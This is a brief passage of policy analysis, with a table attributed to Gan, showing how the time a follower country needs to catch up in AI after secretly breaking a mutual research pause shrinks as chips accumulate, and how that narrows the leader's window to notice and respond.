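Catch-up times also shrink during a pause, because chips keep accumulating while capability stays fixed. Gan calculates how long a follower would need to catch up if it secretly resumed research after both countries had paused.

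| Diffusion share | At the start of the pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 0% | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |

If the share is close to the central value, a leader two years into a pause would have 2.6 months to notice that the follower had restarted and respond. That is less than half the time in Gan's main calibration.
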